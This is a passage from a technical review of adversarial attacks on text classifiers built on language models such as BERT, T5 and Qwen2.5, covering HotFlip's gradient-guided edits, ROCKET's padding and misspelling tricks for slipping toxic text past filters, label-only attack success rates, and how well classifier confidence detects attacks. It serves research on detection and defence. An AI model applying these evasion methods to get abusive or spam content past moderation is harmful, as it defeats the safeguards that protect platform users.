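PWWS, BERT-Attack and the black-box version of TextBugger find good edits by trial, which takes many queries. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible edit at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this for classifiers that process text one character at a time.

Such a classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which symbol of the alphabet it is. Replacing the letter $a$ with the letter $b$, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, changes the 1 for $a$ to 0 and the 0 for $b$ to 1. Let $J$ be the classifier's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a higher loss means a lower probability. For the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, the flip changes the loss by approximately

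$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

where $x_{ij}^{(a)}$ and $x_{ij}^{(b)}$ are the entries for the two letters. The attack picks the position and the letter with the largest value.

If the derivative is 0.3 for the current letter and 1.1 for another, the flip should raise the loss by about 0.8. That divides the probability of the correct label by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, which would lower it from 90% to 40%. With two labels, the classifier would then choose the wrong one. The increase of 0.8 is only an estimate, because a derivative describes very small changes and a flip is a full step from 0 to 1.

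HotFlip is faster than testing every flip. A comment of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 different flips, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. HotFlip needs only one forward run to compute the loss and one backward run to compute all the derivatives.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips, because every later character in the word moves one place to the right. It treats a deletion the same way, except that the later characters move left. HotFlip divides the estimate by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips, so that long shifts don't score better merely because they involve more flips.

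One edit is often not enough, and the best single edit may not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits at each step instead of just one. It extends each sequence by one edit, scores the results and again keeps the best. To score a sequence of $r$ edits $c_1, \dots, c_r$, it adds up the estimated rise in loss from each one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{r} \frac{\partial J(x_{t-1})}{\partial c_t}$$

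Here $x_{t-1}$ is the text just before edit $c_t$, so $x_0$ is the original. The program therefore recomputes the derivatives after each edit, whereas PWWS calculates all its scores on the original text.

In one HotFlip example, editing "mood" to "mooP" in a news text about the township of Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). HotFlip allows a character edit only if the result isn't a known word, which prevents accidental changes of meaning such as "mood" to "moon".

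HotFlip's stopping rule can require the classifier to give the wrong label with at least a chosen confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues raised that level to 90%, beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. The other four attacks, as described in the papers that introduced them, accept any change of label.

The name HotFlip can also refer to a word-level attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the formula to swap whole words, but allowed only words with similar vectors and the same part of speech. They found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit of ready-made attacks, includes a version called HotFlip that swaps words instead of letters, so a reference to HotFlip without further detail could mean either. Word or token swaps are the more natural version for BERT and T5, because these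 models take in tokens and have no derivative for a single letter.

### ROCKET

Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that nobody posting abuse uses any of these methods, because the methods require probabilities or gradients and some skill in language technology. Their program, ROCKET, imitates what such people do. They gathered common tricks from real posts, experienced practitioners, research papers, competition reports and their own intuition, and kept those that anyone could apply by hand.

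The five attacks make six types of edit. Five of these edits change a single word: inserting a space, inserting an irrelevant character, deleting a character, swapping two neighbouring characters and substituting a character. The sixth adds distracting words at the beginning or end of the text. These words occur relatively often in texts with the label the attacker wants, and they don't interfere with the message.

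ROCKET gets only the classifier's label, so it can't rank words or compare two edits that both fail. It first adds the distracting words, then picks random words from the text, makes random character edits to them and checks the label. It continues until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

The added words can be much longer than the original message. Chen, Gao and colleagues measured the number of single-character changes needed to turn each original into its edited version. On a collection of tweets averaging 14 words, the mean was 1,083 for ROCKET and 22 for BERT-Attack, so nearly all of ROCKET's output is padding. The padding makes ROCKET's effect on confidence hard to predict. Misspellings may lower the classifier's confidence, but the padding may raise it, because it consists of words that the classifier probably associates with the wrong label.

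The table compares the five programs as their designers described them.

| Attack | Level | What it needs from the classifier | Source of edits | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Words | Probabilities | WordNet synonyms; names and numbers of the same type | First label change |
| BERT-Attack | Words | Logits | Words that BERT considers probable in context | First label change |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | Gradients or probabilities | Four kinds of misspelling, or a word with a similar vector | First label change, or failure if the meaning drifts too far |
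| HotFlip | Characters, with a word-level variant | Gradients | The symbol with the largest estimated rise in loss | Label change, optionally at a chosen confidence |
| ROCKET | Characters and added text | Labels only | Six hand-made rules, applied largely at random | First label change, or a limit on attempts |

Stopping at the first label change tends to leave a text close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

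### Success with labels only

Chen, Gao and colleagues compared several attacks on Advbench, their collection of ten datasets for tasks where people have a motive to fool a classifier. The target was BERT-base, the standard smaller version of BERT, which labelled between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unedited texts correctly. The comparison covers PWWS, BERT-Attack and ROCKET, but not TextBugger or HotFlip. The classifier returned only labels to every attack, including those designed to use probabilities or logits. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

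| Dataset | PWWS | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUN (unreliable news) | 1.3% (1,707) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| SATNews (satirical news) | 1.2% (2,565) | 30.6% (5,102) | 4.4% (324) |
| Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 18.8% (1,020) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| CGFake (computer-generated reviews) | 69.0% (490) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| HSOL (hateful and offensive tweets) | 9.9% (107) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
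| Jigsaw2018 (toxic Wikipedia comments) | 20.2% (269) | 40.4% (451) | 64.2% (79) |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 0.3% (1,309) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Enron (spam) | 0.0% (929) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 46.0% (130) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 36.5% (177) | 92.4% (306) | 82.0% (53) |

BERT-Attack and ROCKET each had the highest success rate of the three on five datasets, but BERT-Attack needed about six to 72 times as many queries. PWWS did poorly on almost every dataset, although it had reduced the accuracy of film-review classifiers to nearly zero in its original tests. This is surely partly because it had no probabilities to work with. PWWS depends on small differences between synonyms, and those differences disappear when the only feedback is a label that usually stays the same.

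Spam and news were hard for every attack. Chen, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the attacker seeing only the predicted label and to the classifier's high accuracy on these tasks. Length probably matters too. Replacing one word can flip the label of a 14-word tweet but hardly ever that of a 500-word article, so an attacker working on the article gets no hint about which words to change next.

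Researchers have since become better at attacking with labels alone. Chen, Xiao and Liang (*OASIS*, 2026) observed that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts. They used an evolutionary search to find a good sequence of three attacks, testing candidates on film reviews and a BERT classifier, then ran the chosen sequence on other datasets and models. Each attack starts from the original text and uses whatever remains of a shared limit of 1,000 queries. A result counts only if few words have changed and an automatic measure of similarity is high enough.

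Against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the sequence succeeded on 36.8% to 75.1% of texts, depending on the dataset. Against Qwen2.5, a large language model, it succeeded on 40.1% to 60.4% without fine-tuning and 41.2% to 64.2% with it. These were sentiment and topic datasets, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those on Advbench. But they show that a service can't rely on hiding its confidence values to stop attacks, even if it also limits the number of queries.

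The advantage over single attacks is less clear. On Yahoo questions, the sequence succeeded against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 56.5% of texts, and the best single attack on 55.8%. A hand-built sequence that began with that best attack succeeded on only 49.5%, which is odd because adding attacks after a strong one shouldn't lower the success rate.

### Whether readers still understand the same thing

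An adversarial example also has to keep the original text's meaning. The PWWS, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and HotFlip papers all tested this by asking people to label original and edited texts.

| Attack | Texts | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Film reviews (first of two classifiers) | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Film reviews | 91% | 85% |
| TextBugger | Film reviews and toxic comments | 95.5% | 94.9% |
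| HotFlip | News | 87.5% | 85.7% |

Readers coped well with misspellings and somewhat less well with changed words. The word-level tests were small, with about 100 edited texts per group, but PWWS lowered readers' accuracy by five or six points in all three groups that Ren and colleagues tested. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy more, from 90% to 70%, when people had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's suggested replacements are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

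Advbench reports much worse results for word-level attacks. For each attack, Chen, Gao and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and edited texts from the toxic datasets and another 100 from the fake-review datasets. Three people scored every pair 2 if the edited text fully kept the harmful content, 1 if it was ambiguous, and 0 if nothing harmful remained. The researchers combined the three scores by vote and averaged the results.

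| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack's average of 0.35 means that at least 65 of the 100 toxic texts it edited scored zero, because any text that kept some of its harmful content scores at least 1. At most 47 of the texts edited by PWWS scored 2, compared with at least 98 of those edited by ROCKET.

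The large gap between these scores and BERT-Attack's original human test has plausible explanations. A 200-word film review expresses its opinion many times, so the opinion stays recognizable after a few odd replacements. A toxic tweet may depend on one or two words, which are the ones the attack ranks highest and replaces. An attack may also replace more words when it searches with labels only than when it searches with logits. Chen, Gao and colleagues suspect that very uncommon replacement words are the cause. In their example, PWWS changes "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer".

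Misspelling doesn't guarantee a high score either. DeepWordBug, an earlier character-level attack, scored 1.45 on toxic text at a mild strength and 1.03 at a greater one. ROCKET probably does better because its padding does much to fool the classifier, so the original message's words need fewer edits.

Adjusting for these scores changes the success rates considerably. If the scores apply equally to both toxic datasets, BERT-Attack flipped the label and kept some harmful content in at most about 20% of the tweets and 14% of the Wikipedia comments. ROCKET flipped the label and fully kept the harmful content in at least 71% of the tweets and 63% of the comments.

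### What low validity does to a detection result

Suppose BERT-Attack replaces the insult in a comment with an unrelated word, and the classifier changes its label from "toxic" to "not toxic", which is now correct. If a detector flags the comment, that is a false alarm, but it counts as a success because the comment is on the list of adversarial examples. Low confidence may also be appropriate when human readers find the altered text ambiguous.

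The possible distortion is easy to calculate. If a share $v$ of the supposed adversarial examples keep their meaning, then

$$\text{AUROC} = v \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{valid}} + (1 - v) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{invalid}}$$

where the two terms on the right compare the clean inputs with the texts that kept their meaning and with those that lost it. Take a detector with an AUROC of 88% on a test set where $v$ is 35%. If it separated the meaningless texts perfectly, its AUROC on the real attacks would be only 66%. It could also be as high as 100%, so the headline figure says very little about the texts that matter. With $v$ at 98%, the AUROC on the real attacks must lie between 87.8% and 89.8%.

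Garbled texts full of rare words may well be easier to detect than ones that still make sense, in which case detection results on PWWS and BERT-Attack would be too optimistic. The Advbench scores alone don't show how large this effect is, because they describe texts that the attacks produced without access to probabilities, and attacks with full access may make cleaner edits. The safest remedy is for each detection study to have people check a sample of its adversarial examples and to report the detector's results on the ones that pass.

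### Whether edits must be imperceptible

Researchers also disagree about whether an edit has to go unnoticed. Ren and colleagues require adversarial text to preserve the original meaning and contain no common misspellings or grammatical errors. They excluded DeepWordBug from their comparison because a spelling checker could undo its edits, such as those in "a special plcae in my herat".

Spelling correction stops only some of TextBugger's attacks. When Li, Ji and colleagues ran text through Microsoft's spelling checker before classifying it, the attack's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective and from 61.8% to 14.8% against a classifier from IBM. The checker repaired fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which are usually correctly spelled.

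Typing errors are common in ordinary online writing, and misspellings also attract less attention than one might expect. Li, Ji and colleagues asked people to mark suspicious words in a mixture of original and edited texts. About a third of the errors were there before the attack. The participants found 38.0% of those and 30.1% of the ones that TextBugger had added.

Chen, Gao and colleagues think the requirement comes from confusing different uses of adversarial text. Researchers who want extra training data, or who want to know how a model handles unfamiliar wording, have good reason to prefer small and natural edits. They also usually own the model, so they could use its gradients and don't need attacks restricted to probabilities. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter doesn't have these reasons to keep the edits small. Chen, Gao and colleagues also cite research on illicit online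 advertising in which real attackers relied on simple tricks rather than the elaborate methods in the academic literature.

For moderation, the validity scores strengthen this argument. The word-level attacks, which are designed to make unobtrusive edits, often destroyed the message, while ROCKET's conspicuous edits preserved it. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. Readers can usually work out a word with a wrong letter, but changing "good" to "bad" reverses a review, so a classifier should change its label.

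A confidence detector runs before anyone reads the text, so how suspicious an edit looks to a reader does not directly affect the alarm. It matters later, when a moderator decides whether the alarm was justified. A moderator can easily recognize padding and misspelled insults as attempts to evade a filter, but a fluent synonym offers no such clue.

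## Why a successful attack usually lowers confidence

Most attack programs are designed only to change the label, yet the texts they produce usually have lower confidence than clean ones. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the program stops searching as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the decision boundary, where the classifier assigns two labels equal probability. The other is that the edits make the text unlike the classifier's training data. The first would make a confidence detector easier to evade, because an attacker can continue the search a little after the label changes, whereas unfamiliar wording would be harder to avoid.

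### Stopping at the first flip

Suppose a two-label classifier gives a comment a 97% probability of being toxic. An attacker replaces one word at a time and checks the label after each replacement. The last column gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "toxic" to that of "not toxic".

| Text | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" | Confidence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 3% | 97% | 3.48 |
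| After one replacement | 81% | 19% | 81% | 1.45 |
| After two | 62% | 38% | 62% | 0.49 |
| After three | 47% | 53% | 53% | −0.12 |

The third replacement flips the label, so the attack stops. The classifier now gives the wrong label with 53% confidence, 44 points below its confidence on the original text. This drop is a side effect of pushing the probability of "toxic" below 50%. When each replacement changes that probability only a little, the first value below 50% is usually close to 50%.

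With more than two labels, confidence can fall further. At the boundary, the two leading labels have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. With four labels, the confidence there can be as low as 25%.

Yin and colleagues give three real examples. In a text about the Pittsburgh Steelers, replacing "rock" with "trembles" took the classifier from 100% confidence in the right label to 57% in a wrong one. Replacing "Video" with "tv" in a story about a video game award lowered another classifier's confidence from 93% to 57%. In a story about Cisco, replacing "company" with "firm" lowered confidence only from 71% to 63%, because the classifier's confidence was already low.

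Regardless of how the program is written, attackers also have reason to stay near the boundary because every further replacement risks changing the text's meaning. Zhu and colleagues point out that attacks often push a text only just past the boundary for this reason.

### How far the last edit can overshoot

The stopping rule guarantees low confidence only if the last edit has a small effect. In the example, the third replacement lowered the log-odds by 0.61. "Toxic" was still ahead before it, so "not toxic" had to be ahead by less than 0.61 afterwards. In general, if the last edit moves the log-odds by $s$, the confidence in the wrong label is at most

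$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

For $s = 0.61$, the limit is 65%. But if the third replacement had lowered the log-odds by 3.5, from 0.49 to −3.01, the classifier would have given the wrong label with 95% confidence. HotFlip's change from "mood" to "mooP" caused a jump of this kind, to 95% confidence in the wrong topic.

A similar limit holds for any number of labels. It follows from a result that Kalita and Singh (2026) prove for image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Let the margin $\gamma$ be the difference between the two largest logits. If a change to an input changes its label, the margin before the change was at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the logits moved. The proof uses only the logits, so it applies equally to text. Undoing the last edit of an attack changes the label back, which gives

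$$\gamma(x^*) \leq \sqrt{2}\, \lVert z(x^*) - z(x') \rVert_2$$

where $x^*$ is the adversarial example, $x'$ is the text just before the last edit, and $z$ is the list of logits. An attack that stops at the first flip can therefore end far from the boundary only if its last edit moved the logits a long way.

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell how confident the classifier is, because it returns "not toxic" whether its confidence is 53% or 99%. ROCKET's padded and misspelled texts could end up at either value.

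An attacker who sees only the label can still find the classifier's decision boundary, because the label changes there. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes approximating this boundary as one of the two usual strategies for label-only attacks. One program, LeapAttack, starts from a random set of replacements and then, according to *HQA-Attack* (2024), repeatedly moves the text closer to the boundary. This helps to recover the original meaning, but it should also lower the confidence in the wrong label, which makes the text easier for a confidence detector to catch. The attacker could stay further from the boundary, but couldn't check whether the confidence was high enough to avoid detection.

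### Unfamiliar wording

The second explanation led Chen and colleagues to use confidence to detect attacks. They treat adversarial examples as a kind of out-of-distribution text, meaning text that differs from the classifier's training data.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured one form of unfamiliarity directly in *Less is More*. They counted how often each sequence of $n$ consecutive words, called an n-gram, occurs in the training data. For a text of $L$ words, the average count is

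$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{1}{L-n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{L-n+1} \phi(g_i)$$

where $\phi(g_i)$ is the count for the $i$-th n-gram. They ran six word-level attacks, including PWWS and a word-swapping version of HotFlip, against three kinds of classifier on film reviews and news. The average count was lower than in the original for 91% of the adversarial examples when they counted single words, and for 94% when they counted pairs.

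Some substitutions look odd only when words are counted in adjacent pairs. In one review, an attack changed "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" is more common in the training data than "impressed" (22 occurrences against 6), but neither of the pairs it forms with its neighbours occurs there. Replacing words with synonyms would probably lower frequency somewhat even without an attack, because people tend to write common words and many synonyms are rarer.

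Lu and colleagues also replaced words at random, without searching for a label change. A small neural network gave the correct label a lower probability when the replacements made the n-grams rarer, but its probabilities were similar to those for the original texts when the replacements made the n-grams more common. So rare wording can lower the correct label's probability even without an attacker. But the classifier may still be confident. With two labels, a classifier that gives the correct one 5% is 95% confident in the wrong one.

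Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*. They compared clean texts, adversarial examples from Yoo and colleagues' collection, and out-of-distribution texts from other datasets, usually 500 of each. The classifiers were built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model. If adversarial examples were simply out-of-distribution text, a classifier should respond to both in the same way.

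Both models process a text in 12 successive layers, and Chiang and Lee measured how closely each layer's output for a text resembled its output for the training data. In the second layer, this measure already separated texts from other datasets from clean text with an AUROC of about 85% or more. Adversarial examples looked like clean text through the first nine layers and became clearly different only in the last few.

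Classifiers' confidence was mostly close to 100% on clean texts but spread over the whole possible range on adversarial examples. It followed no consistent pattern on texts from other datasets. A news-topic classifier, for instance, could be quite confident about sentences from film reviews, although none of its topics fitted them. An unfamiliar text therefore does not necessarily get low confidence.

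These results count against the idea that adversarial examples are just another kind of foreign text, but they don't rule out a smaller effect of odd wording. Chiang and Lee's vocabulary comparison ignored word order, and their layer measure summarized a whole text, so both could easily have missed a single strange word pair.

Their finding about the last layers fits either explanation. Those layers prepare the final decision, and a text halfway between two labels will look unusual there because typical texts lie closer to one label or the other. Yoo and colleagues' detector flags texts with unusual features in the last layer before the decision. Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial examples it caught had small differences in probability between the two most likely labels, and those it missed had larger ones. Much of the unusualness it detects may therefore just be closeness to the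 boundary.

### Text length and changed meaning

If the stopping rule is the main cause, confidence should work better as a detector on long texts. One word in a long review usually has little effect on the probabilities, so the last edit shouldn't overshoot by much. Chiang and Lee's AUROCs for the BERT classifiers fit this prediction for three of their four attacks: PWWS, TextFooler (another synonym-swapping program), and BAE, which gets its replacements from BERT. The median lengths come from Yoo and colleagues.

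| Attack | Long film reviews (161 words) | News (44 words) | Short film reviews (16 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| PWWS | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| BAE | 97% | 89% | 75% |
| TextFooler with stricter limits | 82% | 88% | 85% |

The RoBERTa classifiers show the same order for the first three attacks. The stricter version of TextFooler does not follow it, though its figure for short reviews comes from only 40 adversarial examples. The datasets differ in number of labels as well as length, with four for the news task and two for the review tasks.

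Most of the clean inputs in this comparison were the original texts from other successful attacks. This makes detection easier, because the clean set then contains few or no classifier errors. But it also rules out a third explanation, that attacks succeed only on texts where the classifier's confidence was already low. The originals were just as vulnerable, and the classifiers were still confident about them.

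In a short text, a single replacement can also change the meaning, and then the classifier has good reason to be confident in the new label. Yin and colleagues tested their uncertainty-based detector on short film reviews edited by BAE and asked people to judge the sentiment of the edited reviews. People judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the reviews the detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one that it missed, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen". "Bad" is a familiar word in negative reviews, so neither explanation gives a reason to expect low confidence here.

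### When the search continues after the flip

The two explanations predict different results if an attacker keeps editing after the label has changed. If the stopping rule causes the low confidence, confidence in the wrong label should rise with further edits. In the worked example, five more replacements as effective as the third would bring it to 96%, almost the same as for the original comment. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, further edits should make the text stranger and keep confidence low.

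For text, the evidence favours the stopping rule as the explanation. In the Steelers example, one further replacement raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 57% to 95%. When Yin and colleagues continued the search in this way on several datasets, confidence became worse at detecting attacks, though it stayed better than chance.

Experiments on images show a much stronger effect. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent to attack 14 networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. This method repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The budget is the most that any colour value may change, so 2/255 means two units on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attack ran for ten steps instead of stopping as soon as the predicted category changed. The table shows how well two scores separated clean images from attacked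 images and from unfamiliar ones.

| Images compared with clean ones | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, budget 2/255 | 37.0% | 82.9% |
| Attacked, budget 4/255 | 10.5% | 80.0% |
| Attacked, budget 8/255 | 2.3% | 72.6% |
| House numbers | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| Photographs from other categories | 85.3% | 84.4% |

An AUROC of 37% is worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. At the largest budget, the attacked image had higher confidence in nearly 98% of pairs, so a detector that flagged unusually *high* confidence would have worked very well. The same networks were less confident about unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, but continuing an attack raised confidence by more than unfamiliarity lowered it.

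Confidence can rise quickly after the flip. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 attacked images and found that confidence jumped to almost 100% after only a couple of steps, while the logits kept growing.

The consistency score in the table measures whether a prediction survives six mild changes, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. If $S$ is the share of changes that leave the label the same and $D$ is the average change in confidence, the score is

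$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

The score worked because the wrong labels often changed when the image did, despite their high confidence. An attacker who knows about the score can defeat it, but far fewer attacks then change the label. When Kalita and Singh made the attack favour stable predictions as well, the score's AUROC fell to 9% at a budget of 4/255, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% before. The score was also worse than confidence at finding the classifiers' ordinary mistakes on clean images.

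The 37% figure applies to images and is not a forecast for text. An image attack can slightly shift thousands of pixels at every step without anyone noticing. A text attack has to choose from a limited set of words or misspellings, and each extra edit makes the message harder to recognize.

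## Measured separation for the five attacks

In 2023, Chen, Wang and Ji measured how well confidence separates clean text from attacked text, for each of the five attacks, on one kind of classifier. Plain confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its own label, had an AUROC between 75% and 84%, depending on the attack. They also tried three ways to improve on it. Two didn't help, but a training method called LM-TOAST had an AUROC between 85% and 88%.

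### The experiment and its results

The texts were reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, averaging 53 words. Each comment has a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and Chen and colleagues treated scores above 0.5 as toxic. Their training set had 48,000 comments. They used each program to generate 1,000 successful attacks on "a well-trained T5 model", then compared confidence on the attack texts with confidence on unedited comments.

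In the table, the first number in each cell is the AUROC in percent and the second is the confidence gap in points.

| Attack | Plain confidence | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 74.91 / 15.66 | 74.91 / 10.79 | 71.10 / 10.28 | 84.64 / 42.66 |
| TextBugger | 79.11 / 17.68 | 79.11 / 12.53 | 74.53 / 11.18 | 86.01 / 45.75 |
| BERT-Attack | 81.13 / 21.57 | 81.13 / 13.79 | 76.51 / 12.31 | 84.59 / 45.08 |
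| HotFlip | 83.54 / 19.01 | 83.54 / 14.19 | 78.69 / 12.15 | 87.96 / 49.56 |
| ROCKET | 77.23 / 14.24 | 77.23 / 11.33 | 64.24 / 9.26 | 85.83 / 42.78 |

If the confidences for clean and adversarial text followed normal distributions with equal spread, plain confidence would catch about 24% of PWWS attacks and 40% of HotFlip attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. LM-TOAST would catch between 42% and 51%, depending on the attack. Chen and colleagues don't report measured detection rates to compare with these estimates.

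Neither the type of edit nor the attacker's access to the classifier explains the order of the AUROCs. PWWS and BERT-Attack both replace whole words, but their AUROCs are six points apart, and those of ROCKET and TextBugger, which rely mostly on misspellings, fall between them. ROCKET uses only labels, but its AUROC is between those of PWWS and TextBugger, which can both use probabilities.

With 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 non-adversarial texts, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. PWWS and ROCKET could therefore swap places if the experiment were repeated, but the difference between PWWS and HotFlip is much too large to be due to sampling.

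The attacks rank differently by confidence gap than by AUROC. BERT-Attack has the widest gap, 2.6 points wider than HotFlip's, although its AUROC is 2.4 points lower. So the classifier was less confident on average on BERT-Attack's texts than on HotFlip's, but it must have been as confident on more of them as it was on clean comments. BERT-Attack's results probably vary more from text to text, with some ending very close to the decision boundary and others far past it.

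Chen and colleagues report only the differences between mean confidences, not the means themselves. An earlier paper, *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), found that T5 had a mean confidence of 94.23% on Civil Comments. Subtracting the differences from that figure gives a rough estimate of mean confidence on the attacked comments, from about 73% for BERT-Attack to 80% for ROCKET. If the attacks had moved in small steps and stopped at the first label change, mean confidence would be only a little above 50%, so many of them must have gone well past that point.

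### Comparison with ordinary mistakes

On unedited comments from the same dataset, plain confidence separated T5's correct predictions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 90.33%, higher than for any of the attacks. But the gap was only 14.23 points, slightly smaller than the smallest gap for an attack.

Part of the difference in AUROC probably comes from mislabelled comments, which normally count as clean inputs when the task is to detect attacks. In the 2022 paper, T5 was right on 86.08% of the Civil Comments test set. Suppose that adversarial examples had exactly the same confidences as ordinary mistakes. They would then score 90.33% against the correctly labelled comments and 50% against the mislabelled ones, which gives

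$$0.861 \times 90.33\% + 0.139 \times 50\% = 84.7\%$$

HotFlip's 83.54% is close to this value, but PWWS is still almost ten points below it.

Under the same assumption, the gap would be 0.861 × 14.23 = 12.2 points, but all five measured gaps are wider. So the classifier was less confident on attacked comments than on ordinary mistakes, on average, even though the attacked comments were harder to separate from clean ones than ordinary mistakes were. This can happen if confidence on attacked comments is more spread out, with many values near 50% and a substantial minority near 100%.

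There is also something unusual about the mistakes on this dataset. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues trained T5 to judge whether a predicted label was right, but hid the comment, so that it saw only "benign" or "toxic". Its AUROC was 5.18%, far worse than guessing. A score that depends only on the label takes just two values, and its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$$

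where $p$ is the share of correct predictions that have the higher-scoring label and $q$ is the share of wrong predictions that have it. An AUROC of 5.18% means that $q$ is 89.6 points larger than $p$. At least 89.6% of the wrong predictions therefore had one label, and at least 89.6% of the correct ones had the other. The label on the wrong predictions is almost certainly "toxic", because most online comments are harmless, and a classifier that errs on them calls them toxic.

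Reversing that score gives an AUROC of about 95%, so distrusting every "toxic" label would find T5's mistakes better than either plain confidence or LM-TOAST (92.01%). On posts from a white nationalist forum, the label alone had an AUROC of 56% and plain confidence 63%. On tweets with implied hate speech, the figures were 63% (after reversing the score) and 66%. Plain confidence did well only on the dataset where the label already revealed most mistakes. The 90.33% therefore depends heavily on the mix of labels in the test set and is a poor guide to how well confidence could detect attacks.

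The mix of labels could affect the attack results too. Chen and colleagues don't state whether their attacks changed "toxic" labels to "benign", as someone evading a filter would, or the reverse. If they attacked randomly chosen comments, most attacks would have changed "benign" to "toxic", because most comments start out benign. A detector could then score well partly by treating a "toxic" label as a sign of an attack. Computing the AUROC separately for each predicted label would show how much this matters.

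### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged, as it always does with two labels. It narrows the gaps for the five attacks by 20% to 36% but widens the gap for ordinary mistakes from 14.23 to 22.71 points.

These opposite effects make sense if many attacked comments are close to the decision boundary and ordinary mistakes are further from it. The table shows how a temperature of 2 changes three confidences.

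| Text | Before | After | Gap to clean comment before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean comment | 99.0% | 90.9% | | |
| Ordinary mistake | 85.0% | 70.4% | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Attack near the boundary | 55.0% | 52.5% | 44.0 | 38.4 |

Confidence on the attacked comment can hardly fall, because it is already near its minimum of 50%. Confidence on the clean comment falls eight points, which narrows the gap between the two. Confidence on the ordinary mistake falls further, which widens its gap from the clean comment. If confidence on an attacked comment were close to 100%, it would fall about as much as on a clean one, or less, so the gap between attacked and clean comments wouldn't widen in that case either.

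Label smoothing trains the classifier to give the right label a probability somewhat below 100%, such as 95%, which discourages extreme probabilities. In Chen, Yuan and colleagues' tests on Civil Comments, it lowered T5's mean confidence from 96% to 86% on correct predictions but only from 82% to 76% on wrong ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

Label smoothing did worse than plain confidence at detecting all five attacks, lowering the AUROC by 3.8 to 4.9 points for four of them and by 13.0 points for ROCKET. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for a similar effect on ordinary mistakes. They found that label smoothing reduces the largest logit most on predictions that are probably right, which weakens the difference a confidence detector relies on.

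This may explain part of the loss, but on Civil Comments label smoothing slightly improved the ranking of ordinary mistakes, from 90.33% to 91.15%. Another possible cause is that the attacks were aimed at a different model. If Chen and colleagues reused texts that had fooled the plain T5, those texts would be close to the plain model's boundary but not necessarily to that of the model trained with label smoothing. The label-smoothed model might even label some of them correctly with high confidence.

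### Training a model to judge its own answers

LM-TOAST trains T5 both to label comments and to predict whether a given label is right. For the second task, the model receives the comment, the predicted label, and a question about whether the prediction is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is the confidence. A detector that uses LM-TOAST must therefore run the model twice for each comment.

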